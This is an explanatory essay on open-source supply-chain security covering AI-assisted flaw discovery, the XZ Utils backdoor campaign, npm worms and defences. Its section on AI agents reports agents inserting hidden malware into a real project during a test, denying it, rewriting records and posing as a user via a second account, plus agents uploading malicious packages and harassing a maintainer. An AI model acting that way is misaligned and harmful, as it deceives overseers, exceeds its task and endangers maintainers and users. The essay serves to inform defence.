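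Different scans also tend to find the same flaws, as Anthropic's own duplicates show. If an attacker's scan had a 1% chance each month of finding any particular unpatched flaw, it would find about 45 a month among 4,458 reported flaws. The attacker's job is also easier. A maintainer has to work out whether each suspected flaw matters, but an attacker can try every suspected exploit on a copy of the software and keep the ones that work, losing only computing time to false alarms.

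Repairing a flaw creates a different risk for anyone who doesn't install the fix. Open-source code is public, so an attacker can compare the versions before and after a fix and ask a model what mistake the change corrects. He then has the model write an input that triggers the mistake and tries it on the old version. If the work takes three weeks, a clinic that updates its booking site once a month is exposed for at most about nine days. If AI cuts it to a day, the clinic may be exposed for almost the whole month.

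The gap between writing a fix and releasing it matters for the same reason. In GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes had not reached an official release by mid-November. If any of those fixes were already in the public code, attackers could study them before most users had an update to install.

VulnCheck offers some evidence that the danger is smaller than this suggests. It credits 442 vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. But these flaws all have a public CVE, usually because someone has fixed them, and a programme that succeeded in getting flaws fixed before attackers used them would produce the same low number. The figure is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws still waiting to be fixed, and attackers can exploit an unknown flaw for a long time before anyone notices.

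Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw within weeks, because users who know about it can at least switch off the affected feature. It would harm a volunteer project that needs two months to fix the flaw, since attackers would get the details a month before the fix. The decision depends on how quickly attackers rediscover these flaws, which nobody has measured well.

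Anthropic also advises organisations to use protections that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as stricter default settings, two-step log-in and complete logs. The clinic can add protections like these itself. For example, if its booking site has no access to medical records, a thief who gets in through an unpatched library can't steal those records.

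## The XZ Utils backdoor

Nearly all the flaws that AI scanners find are accidents, but in early 2024 somebody deliberately put one into XZ Utils, free software for compressing files. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. The flaw was a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used XZ Utils.

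### From first patch to full control

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for nearly twenty years, apparently without pay. On October 29, 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, and more followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the later events from public emails and code records.

In April 2022 an apparent user called Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Tan's changes was taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May another apparent user, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, said his "resources are too limited" and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar wrote in June that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to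 care for the project, which he called "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then asked why Collin didn't hand over part of it.

The attacker probably invented Kumar and Ens, since many of the e-mail addresses in the campaign have never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. But their pressure may have mattered less than Collin's exhaustion. He suggested a bigger role for Tan before the harshest messages arrived, because he needed help and Tan was already giving it.

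By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Tan could change the code directly. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and had Google's automated bug-finding service send its reports to Tan as well. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a service Tan controlled. Together these steps let one stranger write the code, publish it and hear early about any problems, though each looked like useful maintenance.

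Tan added the backdoor on February 23, 2024, hidden in files that looked like test data, and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. The script that activated these files was in the release people downloaded but not in the project's public code. Tan then urged Linux distributions, the groups that package software for Linux users, to adopt the new version. Hans Jansen, another account with almost no presence elsewhere, asked Debian to do the same.

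### How Freund found it

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed the backdoor in March. He was running small speed tests and wanted the machine to be quiet, he explained in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), but login attempts with wrong usernames were using a surprising amount of computing power. He traced this to the XZ library, then remembered an odd warning from one of his automated tests a few weeks earlier. People often say that a slow login gave the backdoor away, and a failed login did take 0.8 seconds on an affected machine instead of 0.3, but Freund wasn't logging in when he noticed the problem.

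Freund privately reported the backdoor to Debian and a security mailing list for distributions on March 28, and published the details the next day. Debian had adopted the latest backdoored version on March 27 and withdrew it on March 28. Arch Linux switched that day to building the software from the public code. Fedora's owner, Red Hat, announced on March 29 that the backdoor had reached two of Fedora's test versions. Red Hat later reinstalled all of its own machines that ran those versions.

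The distributions could respond with so little effort because the backdoor had reached few ordinary users. It had been out for 33 days, mostly in pre-release versions, as Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The clean-up was still incomplete more than a year later. In August 2025, researchers found the backdoor in several old Debian images, which are publicly downloadable copies of the system, and Debian chose to keep them as historical artefacts, according to the Wikipedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*.

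### What openness did and what luck did

Because the software was open, Freund could trace the problem from the login program to someone else's library and compare the release with the public code. By the time he published, one colleague in the field had isolated the hidden program and another had written a script to help administrators check their machines. With a closed product, he could have reported the apparent slowness to the manufacturer and hoped that someone would investigate.

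But the malicious files had been public for almost five weeks, and other people had already seen symptoms. Gentoo users reported crashes in February (probably from an ordinary bug in the same release), and Red Hat's testers saw errors on March 4. Tan published a supposed fix for the errors, which misled people. Users normally accept a maintainer's explanation of a fault because the maintainer knows the code best, so the trust Tan had earned also protected the backdoor after its release.

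Openness also helped the attacker. In late January, programmers working on a separate part of Linux publicly mentioned a cleanup that would cut the link the backdoor needed, and they made the change on March 5. A security researcher has speculated that the attacker anticipated the change and rushed, which might explain some of the errors.

Freund wrote that his discovery "required a lot of coincidences". He happened to be measuring small delays on a machine with pre-release software while strangers were trying to log in, and the backdoor happened to be slow. However, the community as a whole had a better chance of finding the backdoor than he did alone. If 1,000 engineers each had a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing and investigating, the chance that at least one would do so was 63%. Nobody knows the real figures, and a faster backdoor would have been less likely to be found.

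### Burnout as an opening

An overworked maintainer has a strong reason to accept help and little time to check the helper. The burnout that maintainers of large projects worried about in the Linux Foundation's survey is therefore a security risk as well as a loss of capacity. An attacker can make the exhaustion worse, and one person with a language model could pose as fifty impatient users.

Refusing newcomers would also be risky. Most people who offer to help are honest, and Gentoo's bug handling suffered lasting damage when its one central contributor left. Freund told NPR, in *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024), that companies should pay maintainers, as some did for the security library OpenSSL after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw. Pay gives maintainers time to review a helper's work and makes them less dependent on whoever volunteers,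 though it doesn't cure mental illness or expose an infiltrator.

### Why a good record proves less than it used to

Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). At an hour each, that is about three months of full-time work. If AI cut that to ten minutes each, the patches would take about two weeks. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), the maintainer Neil describes how people can already ask a model to choose projects, find problems and submit fixes for software they neither use nor care about.

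GitHub has given projects several ways to restrict strangers. Since June 2026, projects have been able to cap how many proposed changes an outsider has open, and in October GitHub let them exempt people with older accounts or enough accepted changes. Tan could easily have qualified for that exemption. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that such limits reduce the volume of bad submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. The limits save maintainers' time, but a project that mistakes them for protection against infiltrators may review its regular contributors less carefully.

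Projects could also look for social warning signs, such as new accounts that all praise the same person. Suppose one in 1,000 people about to become maintainers is an infiltrator, and the signs appear for 80% of infiltrators and 5% of honest people. Only 1.6% of the people flagged would be infiltrators. A flag could therefore justify a closer look at someone's changes, but not a public accusation.

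### Worms that steal trusted accounts

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account doesn't need to spend two years earning trust. In 2025 a worm, or self-spreading program, called Shai-Hulud stole maintainers' accounts on npm, the main package service for JavaScript. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) explains how its successors spread. A developer installs a poisoned package, which searches the computer for publishing credentials. The worm uses those credentials to poison every package they give access to, and other developers then install the poisoned packages.

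On August 4, 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library, and put a Shai-Hulud variant into keyv and eight related packages, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*. The wider outbreak became known as ChainDrop. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted over 400 affected packages the next day, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* put the number above 1,300. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's title measure the packages' popularity, not the number of computers infected.

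These attacks were deliberate, like the XZ backdoor, but much faster. They were also much easier to notice, because a worm that changes hundreds of packages in hours attracts attention that Tan avoided for a month.

### AI agents that posed as contributors

The best-documented attempt by an AI to infiltrate a software project happened during a test, though nobody had told the AI to do it. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and with some safety filters disabled. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched GitHub for software it inferred a machine in the network would download. It found a project run by people unconnected with the test and proposed a change containing a real bug fix and hidden malware.

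The agent kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the record of its changes. It then used a second account, posing as a user, to report finding nothing wrong. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's *Incident Report* credits human vigilance and adds that in several cases no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

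The fake user resembles Kumar and Ens, but this case involved a misbehaving tool rather than a proven attack by a person. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited the intended solution, although AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later simulations, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer models began the same attack far less often. The model's reasons made little difference to the maintainer, because the malware would have been just as harmful.

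Agents have also caused trouble outside tests of hacking ability. On May 11, 2026, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the package service for the Ruby language, and tried to steal users' credentials. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx attribute this to internal OpenAI agents that were supposed to be looking up information on the web (*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, 2026). They worked from the public packages and don't know whether the theft succeeded. The uploads had the effects of an attack, but the evidence points to misbehaving tools rather than a person who wanted to harm RubyGems. Its maintainers had to suspend new registrations for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026).

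In February an AI agent called MJ Rathbun put more direct pressure on a maintainer. A volunteer for matplotlib, a Python plotting library, had rejected its code because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then published an article attacking the volunteer's character, which the volunteer describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). This was harassment by a misbehaving tool, and there is no sign that the rejected code was malicious.

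Another agent, "Kai Gritun", told the maintainer of the database PouchDB that it was an AI and offered to "start small to prove quality", according to CSO Online (2026). The offer wasn't an attack or even clear misbehaviour, but the maintainer's employer, the security company Socket, warned that agents could build trust this way for a later attack, much as Tan did.

### Which defences would have worked

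*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) matches possible defences to the stages of the XZ attack. The table is a simpler comparison that also includes a worm that spreads from one stolen account.

| Defence | Would it have stopped the XZ backdoor? | Would it stop the worm? |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves every change and release | Possibly | Probably, if the thief has only one account |
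| Distributions build from the public code | Yes, in the form it took | No, if the thief can change that code |
| Signed releases | No | Often not |
| Identity checks | Probably not | No |
| Users wait a week before updating | No | Mostly |

Two-person review would have been hard for XZ Utils to sustain, though it looks like the strongest option on paper. The project had two maintainers, Collin and Tan, so Collin would have had to check the work he had handed over because he lacked time for it. He might also have missed the problem. In February 2024 Tan disabled a security feature with a tiny typing error, and Collin is recorded as the person who entered that change. If a project gets ten changes a week and each takes half an hour to read, a second reviewer needs five more hours a week.

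A reproducible build lets independent people turn the same source into an identical program, so a mismatch can expose tampering during the build. That would not have been enough here, because everyone who started from Tan's release would have built the same backdoor. Building from the public code would have left out the activating script and forced Tan to put it in that code, where more people could see it. Computers can do most of this work once somebody has set it up, but volunteers would first have to change how they prepare releases, which often contain legitimate files that aren't in the public code.

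A digital signature proves who published a release, and Tan's signatures were genuine. They later helped separate Tan's releases from Collin's, and signing takes little time. Newer systems also record which project and automated process produced a package. But Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of one npm package with valid records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the same problem with another package.

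Identity checks might have exposed Kumar and Ens. They would have been less likely to stop Tan, because Freund thought the operation was too large for one person, and an organised group could give a recruit real papers. Michigan can ask the police to fingerprint its cyber volunteers, but an open-source project has contributors in many countries and no police force to vet them. The project's volunteers would have to store strangers' documents safely and turn away honest people who need to stay anonymous.

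Waiting before updating adds no work for maintainers and works well against worms, which people usually discover quickly. Stable Linux versions update slowly, which also kept the XZ backdoor from reaching most users, though a one-week delay would have been too short. Waiting leaves users exposed when an update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. Distributions could exempt urgent security fixes from the delay, but a malicious maintainer can call any release an urgent fix.
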